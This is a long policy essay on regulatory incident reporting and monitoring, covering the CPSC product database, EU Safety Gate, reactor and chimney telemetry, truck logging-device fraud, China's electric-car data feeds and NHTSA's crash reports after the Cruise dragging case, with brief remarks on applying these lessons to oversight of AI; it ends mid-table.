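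The lack of a product register causes practical problems. When a report doesn't include a model or serial number, the agency has to ask for one, or for a photograph, and it publishes the report on the fifteenth business day instead of the tenth. Like MAUDE, the database has no count of the products in use.

The CPSC does not publish anonymous reports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This makes it riskier for a competitor to file a false complaint, but an honest person can still misjudge what caused an accident.

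### Section 6(b) and warnings about named products

Stricter rules apply when the agency itself wants to warn the public about a product. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Public disclosure of information*, covers disclosures from which the public could readily identify the manufacturer. The agency must normally give the manufacturer 15 days' notice and a chance to comment. It must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. If the manufacturer disputes the information's accuracy and the agency still wants to release it, the agency must give at least five more days' notice, and the manufacturer can ask a court to block the release.

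The agency can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. The notice rules don't apply if the agency has reasonable cause to believe the product breaks a safety rule, or if it has gone to court over an imminent hazard. If the agency publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product, it must take reasonable steps to retract it in an equivalent manner.

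Information that companies file under the 24-hour duty has extra protection from disclosure. The agency may release it only after issuing a complaint about the product, accepting a settlement that remedies the problem, obtaining the company's consent or publishing a finding of urgency, with exceptions similar to those for the notice rules. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report early, but it also means that one customer's complaint can appear online within weeks while the company's own file of complaints about the same fault stays secret. California also keeps AI incident reports out of its public records.

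Under section 6(b), a company can delay a warning and sue, but it has no veto, so the Los Angeles Times overstated the restriction when it wrote that the section in effect stops the agency from issuing a warning without the company's permission. On 17 April 2021, 18 days before Peloton agreed to a recall, the agency made a finding of urgency and told families with small children to stop using the Tread+. It had to include a statement in which Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and the treadmill safe. Both texts still appear under the recall notice on the page for CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021).

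Delay is still a drawback of section 6(b). In remarks that the National Law Review published, an agency official called the provision a "gag order" that often forces weeks of negotiation before the agency can issue a warning.

### The Company Doe case

Section 6(b) doesn't apply to the reports that consumers and others file for SaferProducts.gov. A manufacturer's main protection there is the rule against materially inaccurate information, and the first court case over the database tested that rule.

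In September 2011 a local government agency reported that a baby had died in an Ergobaby carrier while his mother was picking strawberries. The agency described the death as "sudden infant death from the infant carrier", but the autopsy had not established that the carrier was the cause. It found no significant disease or injury. According to the autopsy, rebreathing exhaled air in the heat could have contributed, but the manner of death was undetermined.

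Ergobaby objected, and the CPSC agreed that the report was inaccurate. The second version replaced the claim about the carrier with the autopsy's remark about rebreathing. Ergobaby objected again, and the agency again agreed. The third version said only that the cause was undetermined but still named the carrier, and Ergobaby sued to stop its publication.

The opinion in *Company Doe v. Tenenbaum* (2012), from the federal district court in Maryland, shows how little the agency thought a report had to establish. The agency's reviewer wrote that the carrier might or might not have caused the death, but he considered the report eligible because carrying a baby while picking strawberries posed some risk. During the lawsuit the agency disclosed a fire department record from the day of the death, according to which rescuers had found a foreign object in the baby's airway. Ergobaby's medical expert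 concluded that the baby had choked. The reviewer accepted this explanation but still would not rule out a connection with the carrier.

The judge ruled for Ergobaby in July 2012 and barred publication. He found that the report described "no sensible relation to the child's use of the carrier", as the Washington Examiner's *Ergobaby is 'Company Doe' in product safety case* reported. The fire department had written its record months before the CPSC received the first report, but the agency had been ready to publish without considering that record. A short deadline gets warnings out quickly but can expire before investigators have gathered the facts.

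The judge had also let Ergobaby litigate in secret, under the name Company Doe. Three consumer groups appealed, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court ordered the lower court to unseal the case. According to *Looking to Litigate in Secret*, an article by the law firm Morrison & Foerster on Mondaq, the appeals court held that the public has a constitutional right to see court records and that a company's fear for its reputation doesn't override it. The ruling against publishing the report in the database stood, but the unsealed opinion made all three versions of the report public.

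### Safety Gate in the European Union

The EU's public alert system, Safety Gate, publishes the findings of authorities rather than consumers' unverified reports. When a national authority acts against a dangerous non-food product, it alerts the other countries, which can look for the same product and report what they did about it. In 2025 authorities issued 4,671 alerts, 13 percent more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003. They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, up 35 percent, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026).

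The European Commission says the increases show the system is becoming more effective. The growth in follow-up actions supports this, since it suggests authorities are using each other's alerts. But alerts could also rise because more dangerous products are on sale or because inspectors are checking more products.

Companies file through a separate website, the Safety Business Gateway. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately inform the authorities in the countries where it is on sale. If a product causes death or serious harm to health, the manufacturer must report the accident without undue delay to the authority in the country where it happened. Unlike the American rule, the regulation sets no deadline in hours.

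Online marketplaces must also register with Safety Gate and name a single point of contact. More than 1,200 had done so by the end of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products* (2026). Registration gives authorities someone to contact about a dangerous listing without requiring an entry for every product.

### Should an authority publish unverified reports?

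Consumer groups argue that buyers need warnings before an agency has finished investigating. Peloton received reports for more than two years before the child's death, and a parent who had seen them could have kept the treadmill in a locked room. Manufacturers reply that false reports harm innocent companies and mislead buyers. Silverman, who represented the National Association of Manufacturers in the Company Doe appeal, made both objections in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Silverman Comments on Ruling Unsealing Records in Challenge to Public Listing* (2014).

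The Ergobaby case shows that a badly inaccurate report can get past the agency's checks, but not how often this happens. The agency's annual reports to Congress are better evidence of frequency, because they must include the number of reports received, published, and corrected or removed. These figures would still miss errors that nobody challenged. The commercial damage is also uncertain. Ergobaby asked for secrecy to protect its reputation and finances, but the appeals court found too little evidence of how disclosure would harm it.

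The Peloton case supports earlier disclosure, although a public database might not have provided it. The agency cited 39 incidents in its April 2021 warning, but in its later charges it cited more than 150 reports by early March. A database of consumer reports contains only what people choose to send to the government, and customers may complain only to the company. Publishing some information from companies' filings, such as the number of incidents and the type of hazard, would address this gap more directly.

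### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump fired the three Democratic commissioners of the CPSC, the agency that receives these reports. A district judge briefly reinstated them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and in September an appeals court upheld the CPSC firings. *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026) reports that the district judge closed the case on 30 November. Congress set up the CPSC as an independent agency, but the president can now fire its commissioners if he disagrees with them.

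The Commission regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, when a second new commissioner took office, as CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) announced. It had continued enforcement in the meantime, announcing the Johnson penalty in August. Former employees fear that more than a year of cuts has left the agency weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). The CPSC points instead to an October 2026 report in which its inspector general recognised management improvements, though these may not make up for lost staff.

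The agency is also seeking more data from hospitals, whose records can reveal injuries that neither companies nor customers report. For decades, emergency departments have voluntarily sent it records of injuries involving consumer products, without patients' names or addresses. In 2026 it began pressing large hospital systems for records that include names, birthdates, addresses and diagnoses, according to a letter of protest from the Office of Senator Markey (2026). The letter also objects that the request covers conditions unrelated to consumer products, such as reactions to childhood vaccines. The agency would need to identify patients only for follow-up investigations, which make up less than 1 percent of cases, so it could ask for names in those cases alone.

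## Power stations and trucks: machines that report to regulators automatically

The makers of the hip implant and the treadmill could stay silent about early signs of trouble because someone in the company had to decide to report them. Telemetry is meant to remove that decision. US regulators have long required it for nuclear reactors, power-station chimneys and long-distance trucks. All three systems record data automatically, but only the reactors send it live, and only in an emergency.

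### Reactor readings in an emergency

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and supervises reactors, had to follow events largely by telephone. It later set up the Emergency Response Data System, which sends readings from a plant's own computers to the NRC's Operations Center and regional centres (Alemu 2022, *Emergency Response Data System*). Plants joined voluntarily at first, and the NRC wrote to a Connecticut utility to thank it for volunteering (NRC 1990). A 1991 rule made participation compulsory.

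That rule, part of NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness for Production and Utilization Facilities*, calls for four groups of readings:

- the reactor core and its cooling system, including pressure, temperature and coolant flow
- the containment building around the reactor, including its pressure and hydrogen level
- the rate at which radioactivity is escaping
- the weather at the site, including the wind direction, which shows where a release would travel

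The plant's computer must be able to send the whole set every 15 to 60 seconds, in a format the NRC's system can read. Plants normally test the link every quarter. According to an NRC statement on the paperwork involved, they must also report within 30 days any hardware or software change that affects a transmitted reading. Otherwise a new sensor with a different scale could mislead officials during an emergency.

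The NRC kept the cost down by asking only for readings that a plant's computers already held. Under the plan in its *Generic Letter 89-15* (1989), the utility supplied an output port and some software, and staff passed on any essential missing readings by telephone. The NRC expected the automatic feed to be more accurate because nobody would read out or copy down numbers. Callers could then discuss the plant's condition and what its operators were doing about it.

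### Why the reactor feed waits for an emergency

US nuclear plants classify emergencies in four levels: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. A plant must switch on its data feed to the regulator within an hour of declaring an alert or anything more serious. The feed then sends data without further action by the staff.

A permanent feed would add little on an ordinary day. The NRC already has inspectors at every operating plant, and it does not run the reactors. It would need people to watch readings from more than 90 reactors around the clock, though nearly all the readings would be normal, and operators might come to rely on the NRC to notice trouble. In an emergency, the NRC uses the data to judge whether the operator's response and the advice to the public are adequate. According to *Emergency Response Data System (ERDS)* (Alemu, 2016), some states also receive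 the readings under agreements with the NRC.

However, the feed starts only after the operator recognises and declares an emergency. At Three Mile Island the accident began at about four in the morning, and the operators declared a site emergency shortly before seven, when the core was already badly damaged. A feed with today's trigger would have missed those first three hours. The eCall device in European cars avoids this problem because a sensor triggers it. A crash is easier to define than a reactor emergency, but an authority could use both triggers, so that certain readings start the feed even if nobody has declared an emergency.

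### Continuous monitors on chimneys

In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide from power stations and let their owners trade emission allowances. After each year, a plant must surrender one allowance for each ton it emitted. Every recorded ton therefore costs the plant money, which gives it a reason to record less than it emits.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the monitoring rule, known as Part 75, in January 1993 and last revised it in 2008, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025). Later emissions trading programmes adopted the same rule. Most plants comply by using a continuous emission monitoring system, in which instruments in the chimney measure the gas flow and the concentrations of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, and carbon dioxide or oxygen. A computer averages the readings by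 hour and multiplies concentration by flow to calculate the mass emitted.

The plant must record data for every hour in which the unit burns fuel. It reports the data quarterly rather than live, filing an electronic report within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The report is in XML, a text format with labelled fields, and contains the hourly values and the results of tests on the instruments. EPA software checks the file for errors and inconsistencies, and the agency publishes the data. Outsiders can therefore examine a chimney's emissions hour by hour, but they have no such access to the defect reports that companies file with the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

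The instruments are tested at three intervals. Every day the plant feeds each gas monitor a sample of known concentration, and a large enough error invalidates the readings until the plant corrects it. Every quarter the plant repeats the check at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, a test team measures the same chimney with separate instruments and compares the results. A sulphur dioxide monitor that agrees to within 7.5 percent normally needs this test only once a year, while a less accurate one needs it twice, so accurate monitors save money. If the comparison shows that the monitor reads systematically low, the plant must scale up its later readings, but it can't scale them down if the monitor reads high.

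All this costs far more than the reactor link, since the plant has to buy and maintain instruments it may not otherwise need. Some plants may therefore use cheaper methods, such as calculating emissions from the amount of gas or oil burned. The EPA attaches safeguards to these methods so that they don't understate emissions.

### The missing-data rule

Monitors break down, and an operator might be tempted to switch one off when emissions are high. The eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires a substitute value for every hour in which a unit burns fuel without a valid reading. The value depends on how long the gap lasts and how reliably the monitor has worked over roughly the past year of operation. J. J. Keller's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOx, and flow rate* reproduces the formulas.

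Suppose a coal unit without pollution controls steadily emits sulphur dioxide at 500 parts per million (ppm), which at its gas flow comes to one ton an hour. The sulphur dioxide monitor then fails for 30 hours, while the flow monitor keeps working. In the last 720 hours of valid readings, 90 percent were at or below 600 ppm, 95 percent were at or below 650 ppm, and the highest was 900 ppm. The highest concentration that the unit could produce with its fuel is 2,000 ppm. The unit really emits 30 tons during the gap, but the plant has to account for more:

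| Share of past operating hours with valid data | Substitute value | Concentration used | Tons recorded for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | 90th percentile of recent readings | 600 ppm | 36 |
| 90 to under 95 percent | 95th percentile of recent readings | 650 ppm | 39 |
| 80 to under 90 percent | Highest recent reading | 900 ppm | 54 |
| Under 80 percent | Highest possible concentration | 2,000 ppm | 120 |

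A plant with a reliable monitor pays for six extra tons, and one with a very unreliable monitor pays for 90. The rule is lenient towards short failures. If the monitor in the top row had failed for only 20 hours, the plant would have used the average of the readings just before and after the gap and recorded the true 20 tons. Operators therefore have good reason to repair a monitor within a day and keep its availability above 95 percent.

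The substitute value deters cheating only if it is higher than the true one. If a scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, broke down and emissions rose to 1,500 ppm, an operator could gain by turning off the monitor and recording the substitute value of 600 ppm. To prevent this, the rule requires operators of units with such controls to keep records showing that the controls worked properly while data was missing, or to use the highest possible concentration.

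An authority for AI could apply the same principle to an AI agent's logs. It couldn't calculate a percentile for harmful actions in the same way, but it could treat a long unexplained gap in the log as a reportable incident, so that a developer wouldn't benefit from losing the evidence.

### Do the chimney monitors produce honest data?

Almost every plant in the Acid Rain Program has surrendered enough allowances each year. A plant that falls short pays an automatic penalty for each missing ton, originally $2,000 and since raised for inflation, and must also make up the shortfall. But high compliance shows only that plants covered the emissions they recorded. The main reasons to trust the records are the tests, the unfavourable values substituted for missing data and the published hourly data.

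In the 2021 paper *Unwatched Pollution*, the economist Eric Zou studied US outdoor air monitors that run only one day in six. Satellite data showed dirtier air on the days without monitoring, which suggests that people polluted less when they knew it would be measured. A power plant whose chimney monitor runs every hour has no unmonitored days to exploit.

Continuous monitoring doesn't by itself guarantee accurate reports. A 2018 study by Valerie Karplus and colleagues compared readings from chimney monitors at Chinese coal plants with satellite measurements. After China tightened its limits in 2014, the plants reported much lower sulphur dioxide concentrations, but the satellites did not show a matching fall in the regions with the strictest limits. Some plants may have falsified or omitted data. The researchers could look for this only because they had a second source of data that the plants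 did not control.

### What a truck's logging device records

US truck drivers may normally drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, and must then take ten hours off. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made it easy to lie. Since December 2017, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, has required most interstate drivers to use an electronic logging device (ELD).

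The device connects to the truck's engine and detects when the truck is moving. Under the rules in eCFR's *Hours of Service of Drivers*, it records the date, time, location, engine hours and miles driven, and identifies the driver, vehicle and company. It makes an entry when the engine starts or stops, when the driver's status changes, and every hour while the truck is moving. It records the location only to within about a mile, or about ten miles on personal trips.

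None of this goes to the government routinely. The trucking company must keep the records for six months, and an inspector can ask for them at the roadside. The driver then sends a file of comma-separated values by web service or email, or transfers it by USB or Bluetooth. The government therefore does not have to store the movements of millions of drivers, but it also has no earlier copy to compare the file with.

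FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the rule that introduced the requirement, estimated the yearly cost at $165 to $832 per truck. It also estimated that the devices would prevent 26 deaths a year and that most of the savings would come from less paperwork.

### Self-certification and removal from the list

A logging device must be on a federal list before a trucking company can use it to comply. The maker registers with the FMCSA and provides the product's name, model number, software version and a unique identifier. It also certifies that it has tested the device sufficiently, according to the rule text in *ELD Registration and Certification*. Until December 2025 the agency did not verify these claims before listing a device, so a device could look approved when only its maker had certified it.

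Before removing a device from its registry, the FMCSA sends the maker a written notice with its reasons and the corrections it wants. The maker has 30 days to contest the reasons or explain how it will fix the faults. If the maker does not respond, the agency removes the device. This procedure protects makers from arbitrary removal, though one maker told Overdrive that the decision had surprised it and that it did not know what remained to be fixed (*FMCSA's ELD registry cleanup*).

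After a revocation, trucking companies have up to 60 days to install another device. Their drivers must stop using the revoked one at once and keep their logs on paper or in other software. After the deadline, inspectors treat a driver who still uses it as having no device and may order the truck off the road. A maker that corrects every fault can get its device back on the list, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that this has happened only a few times.

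The grace period is reasonable because the trucking company may have bought the device in good faith. But a company that chose a device because it allowed cheating gets the same 60 days, and paper logs are easy to falsify.

### How many devices the agency has revoked

The total on the revoked list overstates how often the agency has acted. FreightWaves' *FMCSA pulls three more ELDs from the approved list* counted 219 devices that manufacturers had withdrawn themselves, often because they had gone out of business or could not keep up with the rules, and only 43 that the agency had revoked. The most common fault was a screen that an inspector couldn't read from outside the truck, which is easy to prove but has little to do with falsified hours.

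Enforcement has since increased sharply. The agency revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80 percent more than in 2024 (Gallagher, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*). The total since January 2025 had reached 79 by 20 May 2026 (CDLLife, *Truckers back to paper logs as FMCSA removes 12 ELDs*, 2026). It removed one more in June, ten in July and five in August.

On 12 November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) revoked 121 electronic logging devices (ELDs), and makers withdrew another 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs* (Lockridge, 2026) describes this as the largest removal so far. The agency's announcements show at least 216 revocations since the start of 2025, more than half of them on that day.

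The November cases involved outright fraud. Some providers allegedly let trucking companies call a support line to erase driving time and create false rest periods while the truck was on the road. Others uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour because someone had shortened the driving time but not the distance. For example, a 650-mile trip takes ten hours at 65 miles an hour, so a log that shows five hours implies a speed of 130. Software that compares distance with time would catch such changes, though a careful forger could alter both.

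### Revoked makers that return under new names

A device's software matters more than its name, but the list has an entry for each model and version. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) quotes trucking company owner Zach Meiborg as saying that revoked providers copy their code and start a new company the following week.

The problem also exists among devices already on the list. Ben Wilkens, head of cybersecurity at a trade association for freight companies, argues in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* (2026) that dozens of registered devices may share the same software under different brands. Removing one brand would then leave the fault in the others. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* found that two of the revoked devices, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, had the same address and owner as a third, Phoenix ELD,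 which court documents linked to alleged large-scale cheating.

A maker may legitimately license its product to other brands, so shared software isn't evidence of fraud. But a registry needs to record which products share it. The same applies to AI, because an authority that finds a dangerous fault in a model needs to find every product built on that model, including those that other companies sell under their own names.

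### Fake drivers and vetting since December 2025

In the most serious known case, a truck hit a bus in Virginia in 2022, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the truck driver was fatigued and that the trucking company, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for drivers who did not exist. When a driver ran out of permitted driving hours, staff logged him out and logged in an invented co-driver, and he carried on driving. The device worked properly and recorded the truck's movements correctly, but under the invented co-driver's name.

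The board recommended that providers keep an audit log showing who changed driver accounts and when. This would help little if a dishonest provider could alter the log as well as the accounts. A tamper-evident log, in which later alterations can be detected, would address that problem if someone outside the provider could check it.

In December 2025 the FMCSA began reviewing applications before adding devices to the list. It now verifies the maker's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures, and compares each application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices. It can approve the application, request more information, examine it further or deny it. This should stop the crudest attempts to return to the list under a new name. But the agency still does not test devices, and makers certify their own products.

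The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* (2026), published in February, credited the new vetting with removing 42 devices. That seems too high for the first few months. There were 38 revocations in all of 2025, and the running total had reached 79 by late May 2026, so only about 41 came in the first five months of 2026. At least 26 of those came in March and May, after the report came out. The department's figure probably includes devices removed before the new vetting began.

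Canada requires an accredited body to test each device before it goes on sale. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby group, proposed independent certification for the United States, along with better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers. Honest companies have a commercial reason to support these changes, because rivals that ignore the limits on driving time can deliver more cheaply. However, certification would not have prevented the Triton case, and a provider could change its software after passing the test, as the breast implant maker PIP did with its product. Oversight after approval is therefore at least as important as the test.

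Fleets cited for tampering also appear to be more dangerous. FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026) describes a forthcoming study by an alliance of vehicle inspectors, which found that these fleets have a crash rate 56 percent higher than others. Tampering may not explain the whole difference, because a company that falsifies logs may also neglect its brakes.

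### The privacy case against truck logs

Many long-distance drivers sleep in their trucks, so a device that records the truck's location also records much of their private lives. In 2011 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, persuaded a federal appeals court in Chicago to strike down an earlier version of the rule because the agency had not properly considered how employers might use the devices to harass drivers. The 2015 rule prohibited such harassment and gave drivers a way to complain about it.

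The association and two drivers then challenged the new rule. Among other objections, they argued that constant electronic recording was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which normally requires a warrant. They could cite a 2012 Supreme Court ruling that police conduct a search when they attach a GPS tracker to a suspect's car.

The same appeals court upheld the rule in October 2016. It found that the recording would be reasonable even if it was a search, so it did not decide whether it was one. Courts allow inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to further it, and the rules limit what inspectors may do. The court found that preventing crashes by tired drivers was a substantial interest, that paper logs were too easy to falsify, and that the rule limited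 both the data and its use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

This reasoning might not protect a similar rule for AI developers, because trucking has a long history of federal safety rules and AI has very little. In a 2015 case about hotel records, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. A law that let officials demand an AI company's logs without a warrant would be less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge if the company could first ask a neutral judge to review the demand. The logs might also contain the private conversations of users, who have not chosen to work in a regulated industry.

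### China's live feed from electric cars

China requires much more data from electric cars than the United States does from trucks. Under a national standard that took effect in 2016, an electric car sends its location, speed, mileage, battery charge, voltages, temperatures and fault warnings at least every 30 seconds. If a serious fault occurs, the car also sends second-by-second readings for the 30 seconds before and after it. The data normally passes through the manufacturer's computers to local and national government platforms. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and General Motors, were sending this data.

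Chinese officials told the news agency that they used the data to improve safety, plan charging stations and prevent subsidy fraud. A live feed can show that a subsidised car is on the road and reveal a pattern of overheating before many batteries catch fire. It also gives the government a copy that the manufacturer can't rewrite later, which would make the nightly editing of truck logs much harder, though the manufacturer could still alter the data before passing it on.

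The drawback is that the government gets a record of where millions of people drive, most of whom are under no suspicion and will never have a battery fault. The fire risk alone would not justify collecting continuous location data, since battery temperatures and fault codes can reveal a defective model without it. The United States requires much less data even from automated cars, whose makers file crash reports instead of sending a live feed.

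## Automated cars: crash reports and the suspension of Cruise

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that oversees car safety and recalls, learns about crashes of automated cars mainly from the companies that make or run the cars. States grant permission to carry passengers without a driver. In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and the company left the dragging out of its first reports.

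### Which crashes companies must report

The federal duty to report comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The agency served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version names 106. Only named companies have to report, and NHTSA chooses them instead of waiting for companies to register. This saves paperwork, but a new company has no duty to report until NHTSA notices it and adds it to the order.

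The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash, so handing control back to the driver at the last moment doesn't exempt a company from reporting. A crash also counts if the automated car hit nothing but allegedly contributed to the crash, for example by swerving so that another car hit a cyclist.

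NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets these deadlines:

- **Five days** after a company learns of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car, or set off an air bag. For cars with an automated driving system, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed away.
- **The 15th of the following month** for less serious crashes of cars with an automated driving system, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a report is due only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.
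- **The 15th of the following month** for important new information about a crash that the company has already reported under the five-day rule.

The reporting period starts when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the claim. The company files through a website, using a form with fields for the vehicle's make, model and identification number, whether the system was on, what the car was doing before the crash, what it hit, the worst alleged injury and whether police investigated. The form also has space for a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. The company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

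### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency extended the one-day deadline to five days. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. A short deadline is of little use if the authority isn't ready to act on reports when they arrive.

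The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports by different companies about the same crash, and the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had nothing to report. It added the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a tow-away was the only serious consequence. Consumer Reports objected to that last change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, arguing that the department should strengthen the programme instead of scaling it back.

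In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the programme for three years. It received 14, most of them supportive, and left the order unchanged. It expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that each takes about two hours to prepare. The labour cost is about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report, which is a small expense for most carmakers.

### What the crash data leave out

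NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and lists their weaknesses on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the narrative. Outsiders need these fields to judge why a crash happened. NHTSA withholds the information while its chief counsel considers the request.

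Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive, so the data have the same denominator problem as reports on medical devices. Duplicates also remain, because two companies must still report the same crash if they have different information. NHTSA gives matching reports a common incident number, but it can miss a match if a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

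Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A robotaxi has many sensors and usually a live data link, so its operator may learn of a crash almost immediately. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some record little about whether the driver-assistance system was on. Their manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention the system. A manufacturer with good data links can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars are more dangerous.

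The order does little to correct this. A company must pass on new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for more. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, by contrast, presumes that a company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have revealed. Without such a presumption, a manufacturer can reduce its reported crashes by collecting less data.

The order also doesn't require companies to report dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as blocking a fire engine. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to address a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles. NHTSA can still investigate such events if it learns of them another way, and the federal government is preparing safety requirements for how automated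 cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

### The crash on 2 October 2023

On 10 August 2023, less than two months before the crash, the CPUC (2023) allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and its competitor Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. The human driver caused the first collision, but the software was at fault for moving the car again.

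### What officials saw and heard

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told the authorities. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) made public, found that more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, had been told of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", and expected officials to then ask questions.

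The agencies came away with different accounts:

- **NHTSA** held a videoconference with Cruise that morning. Technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, and Cruise's spoken summary didn't mention it. Later that day Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, but also a written report that left out the dragging.
- **The DMV** met Cruise together with the California Highway Patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car had moved again.
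- **The CPUC** received a telephone call in which a Cruise official left out the dragging, as the commission later alleged in Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*.
- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies** saw the full video without interruption and discussed the dragging with Cruise, according to its employees.

Cruise employees disputed the DMV's account, saying they had played or tried to play the whole video. A forensic review couldn't establish which version the DMV saw. Quinn Emanuel, which worked for the companies under investigation, didn't interview the officials, so its conclusion that Cruise meant to show everything rests mainly on employees' memories and internal documents. Both sides agree that Cruise didn't explain the dragging to the DMV. The law firm says this was because executives were fixated on correcting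 news reports that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision.

Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports, which a bad internet connection can't explain. NHTSA's form asked for details of what happened after the crash, but Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its report on 3 October or its ten-day update on 11 October. It first described the dragging in an update on 3 November. The form's wording was adequate, but a written account depends on what its author includes, so an authority also needs the original recording.

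The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. NHTSA had had a complete copy since the day after the crash. If the two agencies had shared a case file, the DMV could have seen the footage ten days earlier.

### The suspension of Cruise's permits

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect. The DMV said the car's behaviour in the crash suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. As a separate ground, it said Cruise's incomplete account had made it harder to judge the vehicles' safety.

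The California DMV suspended the permits, although news reports later described them as revoked. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but said that the DMV would restore the permits once Cruise had met the department's requirements. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but a request wouldn't delay the suspension. The company kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, so it could continue some of its work in California.

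Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The recall addressed the cars' behaviour, but the fines that followed all concerned what the company had told officials.

### Penalties for the crash and for the incomplete account

| Date | Authority | Reason | Measure |
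|---|---|---|---|
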